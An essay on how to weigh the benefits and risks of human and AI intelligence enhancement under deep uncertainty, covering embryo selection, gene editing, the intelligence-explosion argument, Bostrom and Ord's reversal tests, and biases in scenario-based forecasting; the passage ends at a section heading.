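# Weighing the benefits and risks of enhancing intelligence under deep uncertainty

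## What is being weighed, and why ordinary cost-benefit analysis struggles

Intelligence enhancement is any large increase in the ability to solve problems, in humans or machines. Some technologies that might bring it about are already on sale, others are still in laboratories, and the most powerful exist only as plans and arguments. Their promoters expect cures, discoveries and wealth. Their critics expect injured children, new inequalities and, at worst, human extinction. Parents, regulators, companies and governments have to decide whether to go ahead, when, and how fast. The standard tool for such decisions is cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the gains and losses of each option on a common scale and compares the totals. It works well for a medicine with a long record, but with intelligence enhancement, problems arise before the gains and losses can be added up.

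### Two families of technology

Human enhancement, the older family, has four main routes: drugs, brain implants, embryo selection and gene editing.

Drugs and implants look weak if the aim is a large gain in intelligence. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024), a survey of ways to make people far better at hard problems, dismissed cognition-enhancing drugs in a single word and was little more positive about implants. Benson-Tilsen estimates that existing devices make fewer than 10,000 connections with the brain, that a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million, and that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. These are one author's rough figures, but Benson-Tilsen is enthusiastic about enhancement and had no motive to play the methods down.

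Companies sell embryo selection to couples using in vitro fertilisation. A company reads the DNA of a couple's embryos and predicts traits from it, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. The American startup Nucleus Genomics offers predictions for height, body mass index and intelligence, along with screening for some 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News (*A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, 2026). The company's genetic model predicts a spread of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital (*Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, November 2026), though several organisations question its accuracy.

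Gene editing goes further and changes the DNA itself, and edits to an embryo are heritable. Using an edited embryo to create a baby is illegal in the United States, and KQED reported that one startup, Preventive, was looking at other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that another, Origin Genomics, wants to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Its founder, Cathy Tie, does not offer enhancement and said the technology "is not ready for that" in an interview excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Why gene-editing babies is moral and certain to happen*. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two allied bodies want a ten-year moratorium on all heritable editing, including for medical use, and repeated that position in ISCT's *Global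 Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). In late 2026, a parent can buy a prediction about an embryo's intelligence, but nobody sells gene editing to change it.

The other family is artificial intelligence, from present systems up to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work. AI is advancing quickly, whereas an enhanced child needs about twenty years to grow up before anyone benefits from their abilities. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) report that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, and that OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics on which earlier models had managed 2%. The systems of late 2026 are a good deal stronger than o3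 and already do part of the work of developing their successors, but none of them is a superintelligence.

### A case where the method works

Cost-benefit analysis works well for a vaccine. The figures here are illustrative. Among a million unvaccinated people, 100 die of an infection each year. The vaccine prevents 90 of those deaths. A rare reaction to it kills one person in a million, and a dose costs $20. To put lives and money on one scale, the health ministry values the prevention of a death at $5 million.

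The ministry cannot tell which people the vaccine will save or kill, so it works with expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For one person, over one year:

- deaths prevented: 0.00009 × $5,000,000 = $450
- deaths caused: 0.000001 × $5,000,000 = $5
- cost of the dose: $20

The expected net gain is $450 − $5 − $20 = $425 per person, or $425 million for the whole population. The conclusion holds even if the estimated risk is much too low. If the reaction kills ten people in a million instead of one, the net gain is still $380 per person. It would reach zero only at 86 deaths in a million.

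People dispute the $5 million figure, but other features of the case suit cost-benefit analysis. The probabilities come from observing large numbers of people. If the vaccine turns out worse than expected, the ministry can withdraw it. The people who risk a reaction are mostly the ones who get the protection, and most of them (or their parents) agreed to the injection. A vaccine also has only one purpose, so a short list of outcomes covers nearly everything that can happen.

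### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economists would call the vaccine's situation one of "risk". Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved that word for cases in which the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with fire insurance. An insurer does not know whose house will burn but knows roughly how many will, so pooling the houses turns each owner's gamble into a steady cost. Knight considered such measurable uncertainty to be, in effect, no uncertainty at all, and used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form the group, usually because the situation is close to unique.

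A common reply is that people can always state a probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in. Knight partly agreed, observing that someone who faces a single case expresses an opinion as odds and then regards it as they would any other probability. But nothing ensures that two sensible people's odds will agree.

That gap can determine the decision. Suppose a technology brings a certain gain of 100 units and some chance of a disaster that would mean a loss of 10,000. If one adviser puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 1 unit and the net value is +99. If another puts it at 1 in 10, the expected loss is 1,000 units and the net value is −900. A tenfold error about the vaccine did not change the decision, but these advisers differ by a factor of a thousand and have no trial data to narrow the difference, so the decision depends on which of them the decision-maker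 believes.

Disagreement of this sort is central to the broader idea of deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research institute RAND, define it as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

1. the model, that is, how the main forces at work affect one another;
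2. the probabilities of the key unknowns in that model;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

Knight's uncertainty is mostly the second kind, uncertainty about probabilities. Intelligence enhancement involves all three. People who study AI disagree about the model, specifically whether machines that improve machines would advance rapidly or stall. They assign very different probabilities to catastrophe. They also disagree about values, including whether and how much to count people who will exist only if a technology goes ahead.

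Lempert and colleagues warn that a policy tuned to a single best-guess forecast may fail when something unexpected happens, as it will over a long period. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that analysis built on predictions can also undermine trust and hinder good decisions under these conditions. Anyone who dislikes the result can attack the forecast, and the analyst can say little in its defense without a track record to cite.

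### Where the vaccine's assumptions give way

The most obvious gap is the lack of past cases. Nobody has followed children edited for intelligence into adulthood, and nobody has observed a superintelligence in action. Weaker AI systems are a poor guide. Kolt and colleagues explain that a model's average error in training falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but the specific abilities that result are hard to predict and can appear suddenly. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the FrontierMath problems to resist AI for at least several years, but o3 solved a quarter of them well before then. An analyst might instead use looser comparisons, such as the history of other powerful technologies. Knight allowed that even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped by almost any common element. That regularity is of some use, but it won't yield a figure like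 one in a million.

Some possible losses are irreversible. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, warn that heritable editing could cause unintended genetic changes that affect later generations, as well as mosaicism, in which only some of the embryo's cells carry the edit. With superintelligence, the worst case is human extinction, and some of the possible losses have no clear upper limit. Irreversible losses not only raise the stakes but also weaken the case for relying on expected value, which rests largely on good and bad luck cancelling out over many decisions. Knight thought that a sensible person would hardly ever treat a single decision as wholly isolated, except one that stakes a whole fortune or a life. Inaction can also cause irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient waiting for a cure.

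Consent is also harder to obtain. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks embryo engineering is the route that will work, acknowledges that the baby cannot consent to it. The baby's descendants cannot either, and other people's children will have to compete with the enhanced one. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. AI's effects spread even more widely. Kolt and colleagues note that developers build many applications on a few large general-purpose models, so a minor defect in one model can appear in every setting that depends on it. Vaccines also affect bystanders, but mostly by protecting them. When one group gains and another loses, a positive total can hide most of what people are arguing about.

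The last difficulty is specific to intelligence. To compute an expected value, an analyst first has to list the possible outcomes, but intelligence is an all-purpose ability. The same skill in biology can be used to design a vaccine or a pathogen. Greater intelligence also leads to new inventions, which nobody can list in advance because listing them would mean having already invented them. They fit Knight's category of events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. Analysts can ignore that category in most business decisions, but when the decision is whether to enhance intelligence, it may contain most of the potential benefits and harms.

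These difficulties don't apply equally across the two families. A drug that modestly sharpens concentration is similar to the vaccine because researchers can test it on thousands of adult volunteers, who can stop taking it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is adequate for such a drug. Embryo selection is an intermediate case, since parents choose among embryos they could have had anyway. Cost-benefit analysis works least well for heritable editing and advanced AI, the technologies from which people expect the most.

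### Why the stakes may be so large

An argument made in 1965 by the British statistician I. J. Good explains why estimates for AI are so extreme. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

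In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as three claims that critics can dispute separately. The first is that there will be AI of at least human level. The second is that, if so, AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow. The third is that, if that happens, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each claim assumes that no disaster, lack of will or deliberate prevention stops it from coming true. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, which some people reject.

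Much depends on whether the rate of improvement stays the same from one generation of machines to the next. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, fifty generations multiply intelligence by about 117. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Both patterns begin with the same 10% gain, so an observer who had seen only that gain could not tell them apart.

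Speed might compound as well. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves machines running at the current speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so the total never exceeds four years. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics would eventually stop the doubling, but doubts that human brains are anywhere near the limit. Enhanced people could in principle improve the methods of enhancement too, but each round would take a human generation.

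If something like an intelligence explosion does happen, both its benefits and its harms would be unprecedented. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and an end to the human race among the dangers. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It calls the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition later writers often leave out. By 1998 Good had changed his mind, writing in a biographical note that "survival" should probably read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over. Barrat published the note in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we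 ever invent*, after Good's death.

A decision-maker who takes both possibilities seriously first sets out the options and the baseline, which is what would happen without the technology. They then estimate the benefits and risks and try to compare them on one scale. If the probabilities are still in dispute, they choose a decision rule, perhaps one that needs no probabilities, and decide how much precaution to take. Finally, they decide whether to go ahead now, later or in stages, and how fast.

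## Setting out the options and the baseline

Public arguments about intelligence enhancement often consider only two options, going ahead or banning it. This framing can settle the choice before anyone estimates a number. Suppose, using invented figures, that success is worth 100 units, a catastrophe is worth −300, and doing without the technology is worth zero. An adviser who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% gets an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = +20 and recommends going ahead. A colleague who puts it at 30% gets 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20 and recommends a ban.

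Now suppose that ten years of safety research would lower the chance to 5%, but that some people would die waiting, a loss of 10 units. Delay is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 300 − 10 = +70, and both advisers prefer it. They appeared to disagree about whether the technology should exist at all only because delay was not among their options.

### The options

At least five options belong on the list:

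- Forgo the technology: nobody ever develops it.
- Delay: everyone waits for a fixed period or until some condition holds. The ten-year moratorium on heritable editing that ISCT and its allies want is a delay.
- Proceed slowly: developers take small steps and study the results of each before taking the next.
- Proceed with safeguards: developers go ahead on conditions, such as safety tests before release, or public funding so that poorer families can have an enhancement too.
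- Proceed at full speed: only cost and technical difficulty hold developers back.

Real proposals often combine these. Bostrom (2026) concludes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, under many assumptions, it would be best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Even people who call for a ban may have a delay in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, want a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI. But Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, and that they suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to help people through the transition. Under that plan, human enhancement would happen during the delay.

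An option is worth listing only if somebody can carry it out. The +70 for delay depends on every developer waiting and on researchers using the time well. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. The options also depend on who is choosing. A group of governments might be able to forgo a technology through a treaty, but a single company can only decline to take part, and the world still gets the technology if its rivals carry on.

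### Roulette or surgery

Another assumption in the invented figures is that doing without the technology counts as zero. Zero is a convenient starting point, but it can make the baseline look safe. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. Without superintelligence, those deaths continue, and other technologies still pose some existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

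Critics of AI development have compared it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player becomes no healthier by surviving and can safely put the gun down. Bostrom instead compares it to surgery for advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live for several months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but success would bring many more years in better health. Declining the operation is also dangerous, and the patient may do best to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but not for too long.

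The surgery analogy gives a better baseline, since everyone now alive will die of something. But that baseline is too static, because ordinary medicine will keep improving. An analyst who credits superintelligence with ending 62 million deaths a year has to subtract the deaths that doctors would have prevented anyway. The analogy also suggests known odds, which nobody has for superintelligence. And people are not equally ill, so a healthy twenty-year-old has much more to lose from an early operation than a ninety-year-old.

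A larger difference is that a patient who dies in surgery leaves other people behind, whereas superintelligence could kill everyone and prevent any later generations from existing. Bostrom deliberately leaves out the loss of those generations by adopting a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on the choice, so the loss of all future generations could outweigh everything else. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns readers, in a preface to its online version, not to fixate on its specific numbers and says that an overall judgment would need to include other important factors.

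Both analogies, Russian roulette and heart surgery, also assume that the person at risk has consented. With superintelligence, a few companies and governments would be deciding for some eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. A competent patient may turn down an operation that would probably lengthen their life, perhaps because they care more about their children's future than about their own remaining years. A surgeon who operated anyway, because the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy, would be committing an assault. A ban also overrides people, including the terminally ill who would gladly take the risk. Nobody can build superintelligence for volunteers only, so someone has to choose for people who disagree, and a favourable expected value does not give them the authority to do so.

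### Why the present looks safer than it is

Small changes in wording can shift the baseline and change what people choose. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain one. This wording counts lives saved from a baseline in which all 600 die. A second group saw the same options described as deaths, which makes the baseline one in which all 600 live. They chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, and 78% took the gamble.

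Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite this experiment as evidence of status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. In another of their examples, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those used to reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group was getting. In that second group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% preferred the first group's.

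Preferring the status quo is not always a mistake. In another study, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90% declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may simply have grown attached to their gifts. They criticize people whose only reason for judging that a change would make the world worse is that it is a change.

### The reversal test

To detect that error, Bostrom and Ord propose a procedure, which they illustrate with a medically safe and affordable way of raising intelligence:

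1. Take someone who thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask them whether lowering it would be good.
3. If they think that would be bad too, ask why the present level should be one that no change in either direction can improve.
4. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning can be shown on a graph, with the level of intelligence on the horizontal axis and the goodness of the consequences on the vertical axis. Someone who rejects both an increase and a decrease in intelligence is claiming that the present level is a peak, or "local optimum". Most points on the curve are on slopes, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were a peak, and anyone who claims it is needs to explain why.

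Opponents of enhancement do not need to explain why the status quo is best if they would welcome a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for example, objects to genetic enhancement because it increases parents' control over their children, but he seems to think that parents already have too much control, and he would welcome less. The US President's Council on Bioethics had misgivings about much longer lives but said it would not wish for shorter ones either. Bostrom and Ord think the council needs to justify its preference for current lifespans.

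Bostrom and Ord consider four arguments an objector might give. One is based on evolutionary adaptation. If a different heart size had suited the human body better, natural selection would probably have found it. The same reasoning applies to intelligence only if intelligence has the same role and drawbacks today as in the Stone Age, evolution has had time to find the best level, and what helped people reproduce is also what makes their lives go well. They argue that these conditions do not hold, because reading and abstract reasoning matter far more now and food is easier to get.

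Someone can also defend the status quo by appealing to transition costs, without claiming that the present is ideal. The United States might be better off with metric units and still be right not to switch. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument against making everyone four inches taller, since that would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. For intelligence, they expect the costs, such as new school curricula, to be one-off and the benefits to be permanent. For example, a gain of 1 unit a year would offset a one-off cost of 5 units in five years. This reasoning is persuasive for curricula, but less so for lasting effects such as a divide between enhanced and unenhanced people.

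An objector can also point to risk: even if our present level of intelligence is not the best possible, changing it could be disastrous in ways we cannot foresee. Bostrom and Ord reply that surprises can be good as well as bad, so uncertainty favours the present only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen science, literature or music. But this example relies on the judgement of modern humans, who benefited from the change, and no *Australopithecus* survives to offer another view. Bostrom and Ord add that smarter people might reduce other dangers, but that claim needs separate evidence.

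The last answer is that, under a person-affecting ethics that counts only people who will exist anyway, there may be no moral reason to create smarter people in place of others. Bostrom and Ord respond that hardly anyone would deliberately choose embryos with severe cognitive impairments, and that the reasons against doing so may also favour higher intelligence. People alive today might benefit from a more capable younger generation, for instance when they need care in old age. Nobody thinks existing adults should lower their own intelligence by eating lead paint. A very large enhancement might turn an adult into a different person, but children also change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody regrets it on their behalf.

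### Why evolution has not done it already

The evolutionary argument also gave rise to a test for the other side. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, start from the observation that attempts to improve complex systems that nobody fully understands often backfire. They ask the person proposing an enhancement why, if it is such an improvement, humans have not already evolved to be that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and accept three kinds of answer:

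- Changed trade-offs. Evolution adapted people to conditions that no longer hold. The brain makes up 2% of body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy, a heavy burden when food was scarce. The birth canal limited the size of a baby's head, a limit that caesarean sections have eased. A somewhat larger or more active brain might therefore have been a handicap then and an advantage now.
- Value discordance. Evolution favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants, and people want other things. Contraception is a clear case.
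- Evolutionary restrictions. Some useful traits were out of evolution's reach.

*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) describes three kinds of limits on evolution. Evolution cannot make some things at all, such as a titanium skeleton. It can also get stuck on a local optimum. For example, the appendix is a liability, but a smaller one becomes infected more often, so evolution could not remove it gradually. Finally, evolution is slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, or about 230,000 years at 25 years a generation.

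Not every proposal passes this challenge. Bostrom and colleagues advise caution about a drug that reduces the need for sleep, because sleep has functions besides saving energy that scientists do not understand well. The drug otherwise seems to fit the first category, since food is now plentiful and saving energy matters less. Their challenge is more useful to a regulator than the reversal test, because it concerns a particular intervention and requires a biological explanation. It also puts the burden of proof on the proponent, who has to explain why the present level isn't best, whereas the reversal test requires the objector to explain why it is. The challenge does not apply directly to AI, which is not a product of natural selection.

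### The double reversal test

An objector might still insist that transition costs or risks tip the balance. Bostrom and Ord therefore devised a second test, meant to account for all four answers at once.

Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. It will cause mild brain damage in the whole population. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Most people would say the population should take it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. The brain damage will heal and the effects of the therapy will remain, so everyone will become more intelligent than people were before the poisoning. Should they add fresh poison to the water to keep their intelligence at its current level?

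Almost nobody would say yes. But once the poison is gone, the population will be in the same condition as if it had taken the therapy without being poisoned. Anyone who thinks it right to let intelligence rise in the story therefore has a strong reason to think enhancement would be good in the real world. The story separates two meanings of "status quo": the present level of intelligence, and whatever happens if nobody interferes. These coincide in ordinary life, but once the poison begins to fade, keeping intelligence at the same level requires interference.

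This is a better argument than the simple reversal test, but its conclusion is limited. Refusing to poison people may reflect a belief that deliberately damaging brains is wrong, whatever the consequences. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that such moral rules could distinguish the two cases, and claim only that the expected consequences are the same. The evidence also differs, because by the time the poison fades, the population has lived with the therapy for years and knows that it is medically safe. People deciding whether to take a new therapy do not know that unless someone stipulates it.

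### The critics

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, accepts that status quo bias is worth testing for but thinks that Bostrom and Ord overstate what their test shows. He argues that they need to clarify the burden of proof they impose, that they miss one way of meeting it, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise. Bostrom and Ord's wording supports the complaint about the burden. They first say that an objector without an answer merely gives others "reason to suspect" bias, but later say that the "indictment" of bias "stands". An objector may be unable to explain a correct judgment. Even proof of bias would discredit only the objector's reasoning and leave open whether enhancement is a good idea.

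In *If and Then*, a critique of speculative ethics, Nordmann (2007) objects to imposing the burden at all. Someone who wants action on global warming has to produce evidence that the threat is real, whereas Bostrom and Ord make people who decline to prepare for an unknown future justify themselves. Nordmann thinks ethical attention is scarce and imagined technologies distract from present ones. His objection had more force in 2007, before companies sold predictions of embryos' intelligence. It still applies to the safe and affordable gene therapy in the thought experiments, which does not exist.

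Nordmann also accuses the pair of a false dichotomy between believing that human nature is already optimal and endorsing enhancement. That is unfair, because someone can decline enhancement over transition costs or risk without thinking human nature optimal. A deeper complaint is that human traits cannot each be changed independently of the rest. If raising intelligence also changes ambition, patience or how people treat one another, the objector and the proponent may not be discussing a change to a single parameter.

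Birch (2008) similarly argues in *Neoliberalising Bioethics* that someone can oppose both raising and lowering intelligence, for unrelated reasons, without supposing that the present level is ideal. Raising some people's intelligence might threaten equality, and lowering it might be an injustice. This does not defeat the test, which requires only that the objector give reasons, but it does show that such reasons are easier to find than the landscape picture suggests. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote, for example, that if only one person's welfare changes, and that person starts at the average, inequality grows whether their welfare rises or falls, which makes the present a local optimum for equality.

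Birch also directs the charge of bias at those who recommend enhancing intelligence, arguing that they assume the status quo will continue. On this view, people think intelligence is worth having because present society rewards it, and nobody knows what a future society will reward. This is a fair warning about traits that bring success in a particular job market, but it is a weaker objection to enhancing the ability to understand a disease or foresee a disaster, which would be useful in almost any society.

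### Changes far outside past experience

The landscape argument applies to small steps. Bostrom and Ord say in another footnote that the test is less conclusive when the change is very large, because a longer stretch of ground is more likely to contain a summit. If summits lay at random, one every 50 units on average, a step of 2 units would cross one about 4% of the time, and a step of 50 units would cross at least one about 63% of the time. The ground might rise again further on, but we can't infer its height there from the upward slope here.

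They suggest extending the argument to a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy that makes up for the damage and then by a recovery that leaves people a little more intelligent. By the end, average intelligence is far above today's. They ask at which point people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. It is hard to name such a point in advance, but people in the story live with each new level before they reach the next, so they could stop if life began to get worse. A single leap to the same final level would not give them that chance, so the argument supports proceeding slowly rather than at full speed.

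For superintelligence, it is unclear what the reversal test should reverse, because building one would add a new and more powerful agent to the world rather than move humanity along a scale. The nearest equivalent is to ask whether the world would be better if today's AI were weaker. Critics who say yes pass the test, as Sandel does. Those who say no can reply that the gap between present systems and superintelligence is wide enough for the best level of capability to lie within it, so they can consistently welcome the AI of 2026 and oppose superintelligence.

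## Estimating benefits that exist mainly in scenarios

After writing down the options and the baseline, the decision-maker has to estimate the benefits of each option. Superintelligence has no track record like the vaccine's, so its benefits appear mainly in scenarios, which are stories about how the future might unfold. Some of these stories are detailed and moving.

A vivid scenario is weak evidence that the future it describes will happen. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely to turn up when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a cure for ageing by 2050, then reads a persuasive essay about one. A talented writer could probably have produced that essay whether or not the cure was coming. If the chance of such an essay appearing is 90% when the cure is coming and 80% when it is not, the reader should multiply the odds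 by 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125. Odds of 1 to 4 become 1.125 to 4, and the probability rises from 20% to about 22%. New data in the essay would justify giving it more weight.

### What imagining does to a forecast

People tend to give too much weight to vividness. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Carter won, so the first group was closer to the truth, but only because they happened to be told to imagine the eventual winner.

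In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely than the others to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record. Students who also had to explain the imagined event answered no differently from those who only imagined it. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind.

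Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that students who imagined an event such as winning a prize later thought it more likely to happen to them. They then tested the idea on homeowners when cable television was new. Some heard a description of its advantages, and others were asked to imagine themselves enjoying them. The second group rated their chance of subscribing at 4.53 on average, against 3.37 for the first. When the cable company later offered the service, about 47% of the people who had imagined it subscribed, compared with about 20% of the rest. Their higher expectations were partly right because people can make a forecast about their own behaviour come true, but expecting a benefit such as a cure for cancer does not bring it about.

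Enthusiasts and worriers also return repeatedly to the same futures. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested the effect of repetition on 30 students. Each student listed familiar people, places and objects. The researchers combined these at random, and the student imagined a positive, negative or neutral event around each combination. The next day, the students imagined half of the events three more times. They then imagined every event once more and rated its plausibility from 1 (very implausible) to 5 (very plausible).

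| Kind of event | Imagined once that day | Imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The small rise for neutral events could easily be chance, but the other two rises could not. The students had learned nothing about the world in between. The researchers had told them not to add details, yet they rated the repeated events as more detailed. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* (Szpunar, Jing and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up on 22 adults, also found that people rated events as more plausible when they had imagined them more often, 2.93 against 2.60.

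The groups were small, the participants imagined everyday encounters, and the shifts were at most half a point on a five-point scale. The results don't show how far a dozen essays about the end of disease would move someone's forecast. They do suggest that the effect is strongest for emotional events, and at least as strong for bad ones as for good ones. Someone who has read many accounts of machines exterminating humanity therefore has the same reason to distrust their sense of how likely that is as someone who has read many accounts of abundance.

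Most claims about enhancement are also conditional, such as "if superintelligence arrives, it will cure disease." In *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork studied judgements of this form using a task with known answers. They showed 30 students pairs of words and asked what percentage of people would respond with the second word on seeing the first. The true average was 9.4%, but the students' average guess was 49.6%. For pairs with a true figure of about 4%, the students guessed about 62%.

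The researchers think that naming an outcome draws attention to whatever fits it. A reader who sees "superintelligence" beside "cure for cancer" thinks of a tireless medical researcher, while one who sees it beside "extinction" thinks of a rival. Each outcome then looks likely, and a person's probabilities for incompatible outcomes can add up to more than 100%. The fivefold exaggeration may not carry over to technology forecasts, which are very different from word associations. But an analyst can still check for the error by listing mutually exclusive outcomes, including "something else", and making their probabilities add up to 100%. This check is safer than a reminder to keep an open mind, since Koriat and colleagues found that prompting people to consider alternatives did little to reduce the inflation.

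### The conjunction fallacy

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but cannot make it more probable, because each detail is one more thing that has to be true. The probability that A and B both happen can never exceed the probability that A happens. Judging the combination to be more probable than one of its parts is the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated the conjunction fallacy with a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Of 88 undergraduates, 89% thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. Perhaps they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes another of their experiments, which rules that explanation out. They offered 125 students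 $25 if the sequence they chose turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One choice was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence looked better because the die is mostly green, and 65% chose it, although it cannot appear without the shorter one.

Experts make the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended, and this group gave higher probabilities. The mistake is partly excusable because each group saw only one version, and the mention of Poland may have alerted the second group to a possibility that the first had overlooked. In that case, the first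 group's estimates were too low. Scenarios are useful for discovering routes to an outcome, but they are a poor guide to how likely each route is.

Fear has the same effect as hope. In a study by Johnson and colleagues, business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for insurance against terrorism. They offered an average of $7.44 for cover on the whole trip, $13.90 for cover on both flights, and $17.19 for cover on the flight home alone. They offered the most for the policy that covered the least, presumably because an attack on a particular flight is easier to picture.

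Reassurance can also be too detailed. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who says not to worry about a technology because of five safeguards, when the failure of any one would be fatal. People generally overestimate the chance that many likely things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, all seven happen only 48% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, at least one happens 52% of the time.

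### Probable, plausible and surprising

Companies and governments that use scenarios for planning often ask for outcomes that are "plausible" rather than "probable", hoping to stretch people's imagination. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether the choice of word matters. In 2021 they showed 264 graduates diagrams of the forces that affect British house prices and deaths from COVID-19. Each person saw the current figure and gave a high and a low figure for the following year. Some had to give probable values, some plausible values and some surprising values.

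The median house price at the time was £264,244. The gap between people's high and low figures averaged about £76,000 when they were asked for probable values, £91,000 for plausible ones and £193,000 for surprising ones. Compared with asking for probable values, asking for plausible ones widened the range only a little, and asking for surprising ones more than doubled it.

The results for COVID-19 deaths are less convincing. With a simple diagram, the average gap was 39,935 deaths for surprising values and 4,032 for plausible ones, but the answers varied so much that a few very large ones probably account for most of the difference. With a complex diagram, the gaps were almost equal. The experiment also measured only the width of the ranges, and wider ranges are not always better. Still, an analyst who asks experts for a plausible range of benefits will probably get something close to their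 best guess, so it is worth also asking how small or how large a benefit would have to be to surprise them.

### From "could" to "will"

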